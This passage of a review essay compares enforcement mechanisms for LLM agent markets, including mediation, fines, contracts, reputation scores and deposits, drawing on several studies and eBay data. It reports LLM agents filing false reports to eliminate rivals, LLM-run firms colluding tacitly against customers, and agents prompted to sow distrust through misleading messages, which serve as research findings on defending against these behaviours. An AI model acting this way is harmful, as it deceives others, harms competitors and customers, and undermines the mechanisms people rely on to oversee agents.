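| Peer sanctions | An agent can anonymously spend 1 to take 3 from another, and everyone hears of it |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim receives 3; an invalid complaint costs 2 more |
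| Graduated fines | A program warns an agent, then fines it 2, 4 and 6, then suspends it for three rounds |
| Mediation | A program carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it, so neither can steal |

The rewiring condition draws on RepuNet, and the peer sanctions draw on the public goods experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

The program that imposes the graduated fines checks for four things: theft in more than 40% of an agent's recent trades, three recent thefts from the same partner, low production, and fewer than two completed trades in five rounds. It therefore fines idle agents as well as thieves. It also misses an agent that steals in a third of its trades if it spreads the thefts among its partners.

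Ng and Shen ran each condition once, for 200 rounds. They added four thieves ("trolls") at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents. The trolls follow a fixed program in which they make goods only as bait and always steal. The table gives the average honest agent's cumulative utility.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | Change | All 200 rounds |
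|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | +13% | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | −1% | 1352 |
| Graduated fines | 318 | 319 | 0% | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | −11% | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | +6% | 1130 |
| Global reputation | 283 | 256 | −10% | 1105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | −8% | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | −15% | 685 |

### What the ranking measures

Much of this ranking was in place before the first troll arrived. Agents with peer sanctions were 129 units behind the baseline after 50 rounds, and they fell behind by about the same amount in each later quarter. The court's disadvantage was 112 units in the first quarter and 94 in the last. The trolls can't have caused the early gaps, so these mechanisms must have made the market worse by themselves.

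Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for peer sanctions to the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents leave punishment to others. But if nobody punished, the market should have done about as well as the baseline. Either the agents did punish one another, which destroys 4 units of utility for each unit spent, or the threat of punishment made them trade less. If punishment explains the whole gap, the 18 agents must have spent a total of about 12 units a round on it when there were no trolls to punish.

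The explanation for the court has the same problem. Ng and Shen think the filing fee and the penalty for invalid complaints discouraged agents from using it, but an unused court should cost almost nothing. A real victim also had good reason to file, because it would pay 1 to receive 3 and the adjudicator would decide from a public record of trades.

Graduated fines are easier to compare with the baseline because both conditions stood at 318 when the trolls arrived. Over the next 150 rounds, honest agents earned about 80 units more with the fines, nearly all after the second group of trolls joined. Deterrence can't explain this gain, because the trolls' program ignores penalties. Suspensions may have kept the trolls out of the market some of the time, and the fines for idleness may have kept wary honest agents trading.

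Even this 80-unit gain could be due to chance. Agents with the public score earned 104 units less than the baseline, although the score was free and they could ignore it. If that gap is variation between runs, the gain may be too. Alternatively, the score may have lowered earnings by making agents too cautious.

Rewiring used the same score and did much better, which fits Feinberg and colleagues' finding that gossip works best when groups can exclude people. But rewiring was already 56 units ahead of the score alone before there were any trolls to exclude, so some of its advantage probably came from letting agents find better trading partners.

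The results are therefore better evidence of how well each mechanism protects honest agents, and with what downsides, than of how well it deters theft. Only the 18 ordinary agents could respond to a threat, and Ng and Shen don't report how often those agents stole in each condition.

### Mediation and the attempt to break it

Before the first round, the agents propose and vote on rules for the mediator, a neutral program that charges no fee. In the example in their prompt, the mediator completes a trade on the agreed terms if both sides delegate it, and cancels it if only one does. Theft is impossible when both sides delegate, so this is what Yan and colleagues call regimentation rather than a sanction.

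Agents delegated 57.8% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no thefts in the rest. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred theft even in these direct trades. But agents could also use their partner histories to decide when to delegate, and the prompt included advice to delegate with any partner that had stolen before. It also described delegation as "your strongest tool against defection", which may have contributed to mediation's high score.

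Utility under mediation rose each time more trolls joined. The trolls' thefts can't have enriched the honest agents, so the rise must have another cause. Agents may have become better at using the mediator or choosing partners. A 200-round run without trolls would help show how much they improved with time alone, but Ng and Shen don't report one.

They also link higher utility to more trade, noting that agents made 8,330 trades under mediation and only 2,717 under contracts. But agents in the baseline made 12,563 trades and earned less than those with mediation, so the gain from each trade seems to matter more than the number of trades.

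In the second phase, Ng and Shen tried to defeat mediation with trolls that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. A fixed program still controlled what these trolls produced and made them steal, while a prompt guided their messages and votes. Ng and Shen rewrote the prompt five times, using what they had learned from earlier attacks. The first version raised honest agents' utility by 14%, but the sixth lowered it by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350.

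Trolls in the sixth version sent 1,099 private messages designed to turn honest partners against each other. A message would mention a real trade, which the recipient could check, and add an uncheckable claim about motives. For example, a troll might say that a trusted partner was saving its best prices for someone else. The trolls also made 766 tempting offers meant to waste honest agents' goods and attention. Honest agents traded with each other 1,367 times in rounds 51 to 100, down from 1,912 with the simple trolls.

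The mediator could not prevent this damage because it protects a trade only after two agents agree to it. Honest agents still earned positive utility in every round, and Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it.

Ng and Shen ran each attack only once, and results ranged from a 14% gain to a 13.3% loss, so part of the loss could be chance, although the fall in honest trade suggests a real effect. They define robustness by comparing a mechanism with the baseline under the same attack, but they attacked only mediation and not the baseline. The agents had also chosen the mediator's rules 50 rounds before any troll arrived, so the test doesn't show what attackers could do if they helped to write the rules.

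### Reputation and contracts across four games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fewer mechanisms but tested them on six models in four games, with three repetitions of each combination. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

Three of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game. In the fourth, the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the seller that named it and minus 2 for the other. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other slightly, until both name 2.

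Under repetition, agents keep the same partners. Under reputation, they change partners every round and see a record of the new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved. With mediation, an agent can let a program choose its move. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each agent does, and a program makes the payments automatically.

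The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
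| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Given the payoffs, reputation should have worked better than this. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains 1. If the next three partners respond by defecting, the defector loses 1 in each of those rounds. Each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the total loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95. A bad record would therefore deter defection if slightly more than half of partners acted on it.

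The models acted on bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had defected in the previous round. But they did little to reward good records, and cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent has little reason to protect a good record if partners don't treat it much better for having one.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the weight on future rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when future rounds counted for less. Agents that cooperate to protect their records should cooperate less in that case, which suggests that protecting their records was not the main reason these models cooperated.

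The fuller record also reduced cooperation, although under the theory of standing observers need to know whom an agent refused. The models may have had trouble interpreting a long history. A system that labels each agent good or bad by a fixed rule would relieve them of that task, but Tewolde and colleagues leave it for later work.

Reputation's results varied widely between games, however. It achieved 0.67 in the trust game, which is much closer to an ordinary sale than the traveller's dilemma is, so it may work better in markets than its average of 0.32 suggests.

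Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. They could not run this test for reputation because partners changed every round. The result suggests that much of the remaining defection came from weaker models, and that competition between models can help cooperation when the rules already reward it.

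### Why the studies disagree about contracts

Contracts came first in CoopEval but did worse than the baseline in Ng and Shen's market, where the contracts were quite different. In the prisoner's dilemma, players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A player that cooperated with a defector would earn 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting as well. This single agreement is therefore enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

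Ng and Shen's agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each delivery. They drew up 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were rejected and 725 expired without an answer. Agents broke 708 (21.3%) of the 3,330 that reached the delivery stage. The penalty of 6 was well above what an agent saves by stealing one item, so many of these breaches probably weren't calculated thefts. Trolls may have signed some of the contracts, and other agents may not have had the goods when delivery was due. A larger penalty would not help in either case, and it could make honest agents more reluctant to sign.

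The studies also have very different baselines. CoopEval's models almost always defected without a mechanism, so contracts had a lot of room to increase cooperation. Ng and Shen's agents already traded successfully by remembering their partners. Contracts lowered their utility by 47 units in the first 50 rounds, when there were no trolls. In the last 50 rounds, agents earned 287 with contracts and 283 in the baseline. Contracts apparently protected agents from trolls, but the benefit barely exceeded the utility lost in arranging them, even when these thieves made up nearly half the market.

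### A written rule with and without penalties

A norm can also forbid agents to cooperate when their cooperation harms outsiders. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each decide how much to produce of two products. Prices fall as total output rises. Earlier work had found that firms run by language models learn to divide such a market, each specialising in one product, even though they can't communicate. This is a form of collusion that raises prices for customers.

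The researchers compared firms under no rule, firms whose prompts banned collusion, and firms in a market monitored by a program that imposed penalties. The program first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and finally suspended the firm. Each condition had 90 runs, which used three models, alone or in mixed pairs.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
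|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no consistent effect. Average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

The size of the fines helps explain this. A firm fined 35% of its profit keeps 65%, so even if the program catches it every time, collusion still pays when it raises profit by more than 54%. With a 75% fine, collusion would have to more than quadruple profit to pay. Increasing the fine therefore lets the program start with a small fine without leaving persistent collusion profitable.

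The threat alone was rarely enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, with 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Firms may well have changed course after a warning or fine to avoid the next fine, which would still be deterrence.

The penalties also came with better information than the written ban. In each round, firms learned their status and how to restore it, including advice to "diversify across commodities". Merchants in Yang and colleagues' study likewise became more honest when a penalty came with instructions for responding to it. No condition gave firms these notices without the fines, so the study of firms can't separate the effects of the penalty and the advice.

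It is also unclear how much customers gained. The program based its penalties partly on specialisation and market concentration, the same two indicators the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could have scored well on both by producing some of each product while keeping total output low. Average total profit fell by 16%, but the fines caused some of that fall.

Suspension is an awkward penalty in a two-firm market because it leaves customers with a monopoly while it lasts. The program suspended firms only 12 times and blocked another 244 suspension requests because the evidence of collusion had not persisted long enough. Exclusion is a better penalty in markets with enough other sellers to replace the excluded one.

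### Preventing violations or punishing them

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing theft works better than punishing it, but the other two studies don't fully support this. CoopEval's contracts let agents defect but penalized them for it, and did at least as well as mediation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program reduced collusion without overruling any firm's production decision.

Mediation, automatic contracts and fines imposed by a program all spare honest agents the work of enforcement. Agents had to give up utility to use peer sanctions or the court, and had to negotiate each of Ng and Shen's contracts. The evidence therefore supports automatic, low-burden enforcement more clearly than it supports prevention over punishment.

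Prevention also works on agents that don't respond to incentives. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, points out that an agent with no memory between sessions can't learn from a penalty. The protocol therefore uses containment as well as deterrence, by limiting how quickly an agent can act or suspending its privileges. It also notifies the agent's operator, who may be able to fix the fault.

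Prevention also avoids the risk of fining an innocent agent, because nobody has to establish guilt afterwards. An agent that delegates a trade protects itself, so it has no reason to leave prevention to others.

But a program can prevent only the violations it can detect in advance. It can swap an item of one good for an item of another, but it may be unable to check whether a data set is accurate or whether a customer needed an expensive repair. In the two-firm market, no single production decision is obviously collusive, and a program that blocked suspicious ones would have to set output itself. Voluntary protection also depends on agents using it. In CoopEval, GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation and often failed to delegate when it should have. A market could use mediation for simple exchanges and keep penalties for quality disputes and collusion.

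### Proportion, recovery and repair

All three studies mainly measure how much cooperation or utility a mechanism produces. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for a 2026 machine learning workshop, argues that sanctions should also be understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and that experiments should vary how agents can repair the damage. It reports no such experiments, but its criteria reveal differences that do not show up in a ranking by utility.

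Ng and Shen's court does poorly on proportionality because it fines a guilty agent 5 however much it stole. If stealing saves a thief about 1 per item, the fine is about five times the gain from stealing one item but only about equal to the gain from stealing five. The fines used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues are more proportional because they rise with profit and repeated violations.

Sanctions also differ in how easily an agent can recover from them. In Ng and Shen's market, an agent moves back down the scale of fines after two rounds without a violation. The public score recovers much more slowly. After a single theft, an agent that had a perfect score needs 22 honest trades to return to 0.99. That may be reasonable for a deliberate theft, but it is harsh for a single mistake if partners avoid anyone with less than a perfect score.

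Ng and Shen's court compensates victims, while fines and suspensions give them nothing. A theft victim pays 1 to file and receives 3, the value of one stolen item. The payment for a broken contract is 6. Average utility doesn't measure whether victims recovered or how evenly the benefits were spread. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, mediation scored 0.221 and graduated fines 0.068. A designer who cares about the worst-off agents might therefore prefer the fines, even though mediation produced about 21% more utility.

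## False reports, new identities and other abuse of enforcement

Almost all enforcement relies on information from agents with their own interests. A complaint or rating may be false, and a cheat may now be using a different name. The attackers in Ng and Shen's mediated market did much of their damage with misleading private messages. The CARP penalty ignores a small share of complaints because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, but a rival can deliberately file as many false complaints as it needs to trigger the penalty.

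### Reporting rivals to get rid of them

Ye and Steinhardt studied false reports in three simulated environments. In the first, agents write advertisements and 64 simulated users vote for their favorites. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake. Half the agents in each environment are meant to comply with its norms and half are not. Any agent can report another. If the target is removed, it gets no rewards for the rest of the 15 rounds.

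The researchers made some agents non-compliant by training them further on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which related to the three environments. The compliant agents in those runs were the same model trained further on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers prompted the non-compliant agents to win at all costs, and in the two harshest prompts they also suggested using reports to remove competitors.

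At first, any report immediately removed the agent it named. In the advertising and chatbot markets, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed a much larger share of false reports than the compliant agents did. Nobody had trained them to misuse reports, but some said they did so to remove rivals, and one wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Compliant agents left these two markets almost as fast as violators did.

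In the fishery, the same kind of agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to rivals being interchangeable in the first two markets. An honest advertiser takes as many votes as a dishonest one, so an agent gains by removing either. In the fishery, the heaviest fishers do the most harm to everyone else. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round under the simulation's growth formula, and one agent may take up to 100, so removing a greedy fisher saves far more fish than removing a restrained one.

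Accurate reports may also have been easier to file in the fishery, where every agent could see what the others had caught. An advertising agent saw only the most popular posts and had to judge whether a claim was deceptive. Self-interest also failed to restrain some agents. Those prompted to win aggressively in the fishery filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

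In the chatbot study, agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers added a reminder to consider both their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Compliant agents received the same reminder, so it can't explain the difference between the two groups, but it may have given agents the idea that reporting could help them win.

### Five ways to act on a report

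Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules for deciding what to do with a report.

1. *Naive*: remove the target of any report.
2. *Checked*: have a small language model check each report against the target's recent actions, and remove the target only if the model confirms a violation.
3. *Backfire*: check each report, and remove its author if the model rejects it.
4. *RepVote*: give each agent a score based on the accuracy of its past reports, and let low-scoring agents trigger fewer checks.
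5. *EscRepVote*: do the same, but count each further false report more heavily than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has the score

(α + v)/(α + β + v + f),

where α = 2 and β = 1 give every newcomer a score of 2/3, or 0.67. Each report adds its author's score to a running total for the target. When the total reaches 0.67, the program checks the target and resets the total. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the newcomer's score falls to 2/4, so its next report needs support from another.

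EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k = 3, so the first false report counts as 3 and the second as 6. A newcomer's score falls from 0.67 to 2/6 (0.33) after one false report and to 2/12 (0.17) after two. Four of its reports against the same target would then be needed to trigger a check.

The score affects only whether the program checks a report. The small model must still confirm a violation before any removal under these two rules, so a false report removes an innocent agent only when that model makes a mistake. A good reporting score gives an agent more chances to benefit from such mistakes.

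### Laundering a reputation

An agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call *reputation laundering*. Under RepVote, a newcomer that files two true reports and then a false one has a score of (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1), the same 0.67 it started with. It can repeat this indefinitely, and each false report will trigger a check. An agent that files two false reports for every true one still keeps a score of about 0.33.

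The table uses Ye and Steinhardt's formulas to show how many true reports an agent needs to keep its starting score. It includes a rule that counts every false report three times but doesn't escalate.

| False reports filed | True reports needed: RepVote | Each false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

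Escalation makes laundering impractical over time, but it also penalizes honest agents that make occasional mistakes. If the checking model rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the same formula puts the agent's score below its starting level after a little over 100 reports and at about 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a platform that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues recommend short punishments when some reports are wrong.

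### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 settings, combining three environments with four kinds of non-compliant agent. Their score compares how fast a rule removes violators with how fast it removes compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Settings in which it scored highest | Lowest score | Highest score |
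|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never came close to random. Backfire won more settings than any other rule, all of them with prompts that encouraged agents to misuse reports, but it also had the lowest score in the table. (The highest belonged to RepVote, in the fishery.)

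This is one of the few direct comparisons of exclusion with reputational loss, since Backfire removes false reporters while RepVote and EscRepVote only reduce their influence. Removal works well against agents that file false reports constantly, because each rejected report identifies one of them. When false reports are less frequent, Backfire does more harm to honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate reports the small model rejects. A designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

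The results don't show that a low score deterred any agents. Agents weren't told directly which reports the program had verified, and the only lasting sign of a sanction was a list of removed agents. EscRepVote probably helped by filtering out unreliable reports, which is closer to incapacitation than to deterrence.

Small differences between the rules may be due to chance. In the same setting, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four. The division into good and bad agents is also crude, because a single violation in any round makes an agent a violator for the whole run. An agent removed early has fewer rounds in which to break a norm, so some agents may count as wrongly removed only because the rule removed them before they broke one.

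Another language model labeled agents as violators. Its labels matched those of a more expensive model for 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors were mostly missed violations. Unlike the small model that checked reports, it could read the agents' private reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a skilled attacker could target the checking model, which none of their agents were set up to do.

### Starting again under a new name

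The agents in these simulations could not change their identities. If they could register again, an agent with a score of 0.17 could return as a newcomer with 0.67, and escalation would achieve little.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for websites where users can change their names with a few keystrokes. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Some agents leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name.

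If names are permanent and no more than half the agents leave each round, the group can sustain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. But if agents can change names at will, a cheat can take a new name after each defection and find another partner that cooperates with newcomers, so it earns 2 in every round instead of 1.

One solution is for newcomers to accept poor treatment from established agents. A cheat that takes a new name gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 in the next round, when an established partner exploits it and it gets −1 instead of 1. However, honest newcomers receive the same treatment. If a tenth of agents are new and are treated this way for one round, 18% of pairs have one newcomer and one established agent. Each such pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, so the group loses 9% of what it could have earned.

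Friedman and Resnick considered a gentler rule, under which agents distrust newcomers only if an established agent misbehaved in the previous round. This does not reduce cooperation as long as nobody misbehaves, but a single accident or malicious agent makes everyone distrust newcomers. They proved that when a small share of agents make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than dues. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when agents can freely change their names.

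*Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies this problem to AI agents, whose owners can automatically create and coordinate new identities. An agent can build a good reputation, give it up for one large gain and come back under another name. Exclusion then amounts to a fine no larger than the price of a new identity.

A new identity would have to cost at least 8 to deter the data seller that gains 4 by cheating and has a 50% chance of detection. Dues could impose that cost, but at δ = 0.9 a newcomer that earns 1 a round would have to go without profit for 21 rounds. Honest newcomers would lose nearly 90% of the value of joining, so few would join if they could trade elsewhere.

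Enforcers must also decide whether a copy of an agent should inherit the original's record. If it doesn't, copying is another way to get a new name. If it does, an owner can use one good record for several thefts at once. Five copies that each steal 4 units in the same round gain 20. If the copies together had no more future trade than the original, they lose only the 9 units that this trade was worth.

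### Deposits and verified owners

An entry fee discourages agents from taking new identities without subjecting newcomers to 21 rounds of poor treatment. Friedman and Resnick note that a fee is a transfer, so it wastes less than a slow registration process, but it keeps out agents that expect to earn little. A refundable deposit is easier on honest agents because they get it back when they leave, though it still shuts out those that can't raise the money.

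A deposit of 8 would deter the data seller whatever name it used, and the platform wouldn't need to know who owned the seller. But a deposit fixed at 8 gives little protection against a theft worth 100, so the deposit has to grow with the value at stake. Someone must also decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. This makes false reports more harmful, because a mistaken judgment can cost an honest seller 8 units.

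The alternative is to tie each agent to an owner whose identity has been verified. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a *Sybil attack* in which an agent registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. If every identity can be traced to a verified owner, the reputation system can disregard endorsements that all come from the same owner. A platform could also exclude the owner's other agents and collect fines from the owner, which would make exclusion and material penalties more effective.

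Verifying that each account belongs to a different individual is harder for programs than for people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that the methods used for people rely on biometrics or social ties, while an agent has no body and is very easy to copy. It suggests statements from operators, model fingerprints or deposits as substitutes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry of agents, recommends grouping reviewers by the source of their funds and limiting how much each group can affect a rating.

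A verified name also doesn't guarantee that the same agent is behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats an agent that switches to a different or malicious model while running, and an owner who denies responsibility for what the agent did. After such a switch, partners would rely on a record based on another model's behavior.

Friedman and Resnick's proposal protects privacy better than public verification. An issuer gives each person one certificate per community, using encryption so that the certificate doesn't reveal who the person is. Exclusion then works because a cheat can't get a second certificate for that community. For AI agents, the issuer would have to give certificates to the agents' owners and prevent an owner from using several companies to collect more than one.

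*AgentValve* (2026) limits how much a buyer can lose, since a high rating doesn't show how much money the buyer can safely risk. In the network it describes, trust has a limited capacity, like a credit limit, and an attacker can't get honest agents to extend more trust to its part of the network by adding fake identities there. This doesn't stop a cheat from returning under a new identity, but it can make each return less profitable.

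Deposits seem better for small, anonymous trades whose outcome a program can check. Requiring verified owners is more useful when a violation could cost far more than any reasonable deposit, or when it might not be discovered for months. Neither remedy prevents a verified agent who can pay a deposit from lying about its rivals.

### Liars, slanderers and camouflage

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tested a reputation system called Cairn against several kinds of dishonest agent. Cairn lets agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards from 0 to 1. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, so others can tell a newcomer from an agent with a mixed record.

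Cairn limits the effect of any single rating. One rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. By the same formula, ten such ratings would lower it to about 0.18, so the limit gives little protection if an attacker can easily rate under ten names.

In the simulations, some agents always gave wrong answers, and Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identified them. They used the F1 measure, which is 1 if the scores identify all of these agents and no others. The F1 value depended on how agents chose partners.

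| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the partner had a higher score | 0.94 |
| Only partners above a fixed score and confidence | 0.07 |

The strict rule failed because agents stopped dealing with anyone who had a low score, so nobody gathered the further evidence needed to identify the liars. The liars may not have done more harm as a result, since an agent that nobody uses can't mislead anyone. But the strict rule also makes it hard to recover from a false accusation. Newcomers have a similar problem, because an agent needs at least two recent ratings to pass the confidence test. A market that excludes agents may therefore need to send them an occasional low-value trade to find out whether they deserve to be excluded.

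Slanderers, which rated every other agent 0, did almost no damage while they were a clear minority. As they approached half the population, nearly every honest agent looked dishonest. If honest raters give a good agent 1 and slanderers give it 0, its average rating is the share of honest raters, so the outcome changes sharply around the halfway point. Agents that praised their own group and rated everyone else 0 were also easy to detect only while they were a minority. An attacker that can create identities freely can make itself the majority, so these defences depend on first preventing that.

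Camouflaged agents answered correctly until they had a good record and then began giving wrong answers. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period. Other agents then mostly avoided them, but as the bad ratings faded, the camouflaged agents attracted partners again until new ratings exposed them. Letting old ratings fade gives reformed agents a second chance, but it also lets unreformed agents cheat at least one more partner before they are caught again.

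Warnings were also harder to find than recommendations. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, so an agent that finds no warning shouldn't assume none exists.

### Reputation weights before formal sanctions

In the *Deliberative Curation* protocol for shared knowledge bases, agents vote on which entries to accept, and votes count for more if an agent's past votes matched the group's decisions. Newcomers' votes carry the minimum weight, whereas newcomers in Ye and Steinhardt's system can trigger a check with their first report. *Deliberative Curation* also uses formal sanctions, which start with warnings and end with a ban.

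The simulation had 100 agents of seven types, including honest, malicious and faulty ones, and some that built up trust before exploiting it. The table shows how many of the entries accepted into the knowledge base were good.

| Version | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
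| Without formal sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points when more agents were honest and 6.9 when fewer were. Hiding votes until voting closed helped even more, because it stopped some agents from copying the voter with the best reputation. Publishing reputations can therefore give a few trusted agents too much influence, even if none of them abuses it.

Removing the formal sanctions changed nothing because no agent ever triggered one. The paper suggests that reputation weights may have reduced the influence of bad agents before they broke enough rules to face a sanction, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient for the length of the simulation. The first explanation would be good evidence for relying on reputation, but the results don't show which is correct. Running the simulation again with lower thresholds would help settle this.

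The published figures list 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or faulty agents as wrongly sanctioned in the two scenarios, although no sanctions occurred. The same percentages appear for the version without sanctions. They may count agents that the program misclassified.

The reputation scores in *Deliberative Curation* reward agreement with the weighted majority, and the paper acknowledges that its argument for them is partly circular. Honest agents gain influence if they already have enough to decide most votes. If dishonest agents have more, the scores could favour them instead. Giving newcomers a minimum weight limits what each fake identity can do, but if that minimum is a fiftieth of a trusted agent's weight, 500 new identities can outvote nine trusted agents. The paper therefore also calls for limits on creating identities and registration costs for their operators.

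## What systems in use show

Attackers in a simulation do what researchers program or prompt them to do. Systems in use have real attackers, real money and unplanned mistakes, but everyone in them usually faces the same rules, so there is no comparable group without the sanction. If few violations are recorded, the sanction may have deterred participants, they may have had no reason to break the rules, or violations may have gone unnoticed. Of the systems below, researchers have run a proper experiment only on eBay. It tested how buyers respond to a seller's record, not whether the record keeps sellers honest.

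### What a good record earns on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. In the early 2000s, each listing showed how many people had rated the seller positively minus how many had rated them negatively. Apart from pursuing fraud, eBay didn't penalise sellers with bad records, so a low score hurt a seller only through how later buyers responded to it.

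Many earlier studies compared prices across sellers with different scores, but sellers with high scores may also write better listings or answer questions faster. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) removed most of these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, a co-author of the paper, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to be sold under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings.

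Across 198 pairs of lots, 63% of those listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 sale. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who trusted their own experience with the dealer. People who had rated him before the experiment placed 24% of the bids on his lots under the established name and 11% under the new names, counting each bidder once per lot.

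A second experiment tested the effect of negative ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and left each seller one or two negative comments saying that the goods were not as described. The dealer then listed 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no clear difference in price.

The sample was small, but buyers who ignored the ratings missed useful information. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those who also had one neutral or negative rating received another on 2.5% of their next sales, while those with none received one on 0.7%.

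Resnick and colleagues think that most buyers never saw the negative ratings, because the listing showed only the net score and buyers had to click to see more. Consistent with this, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. A buying agent could easily read every comment, but the language models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when they had a fuller record, so more information may not help by itself.

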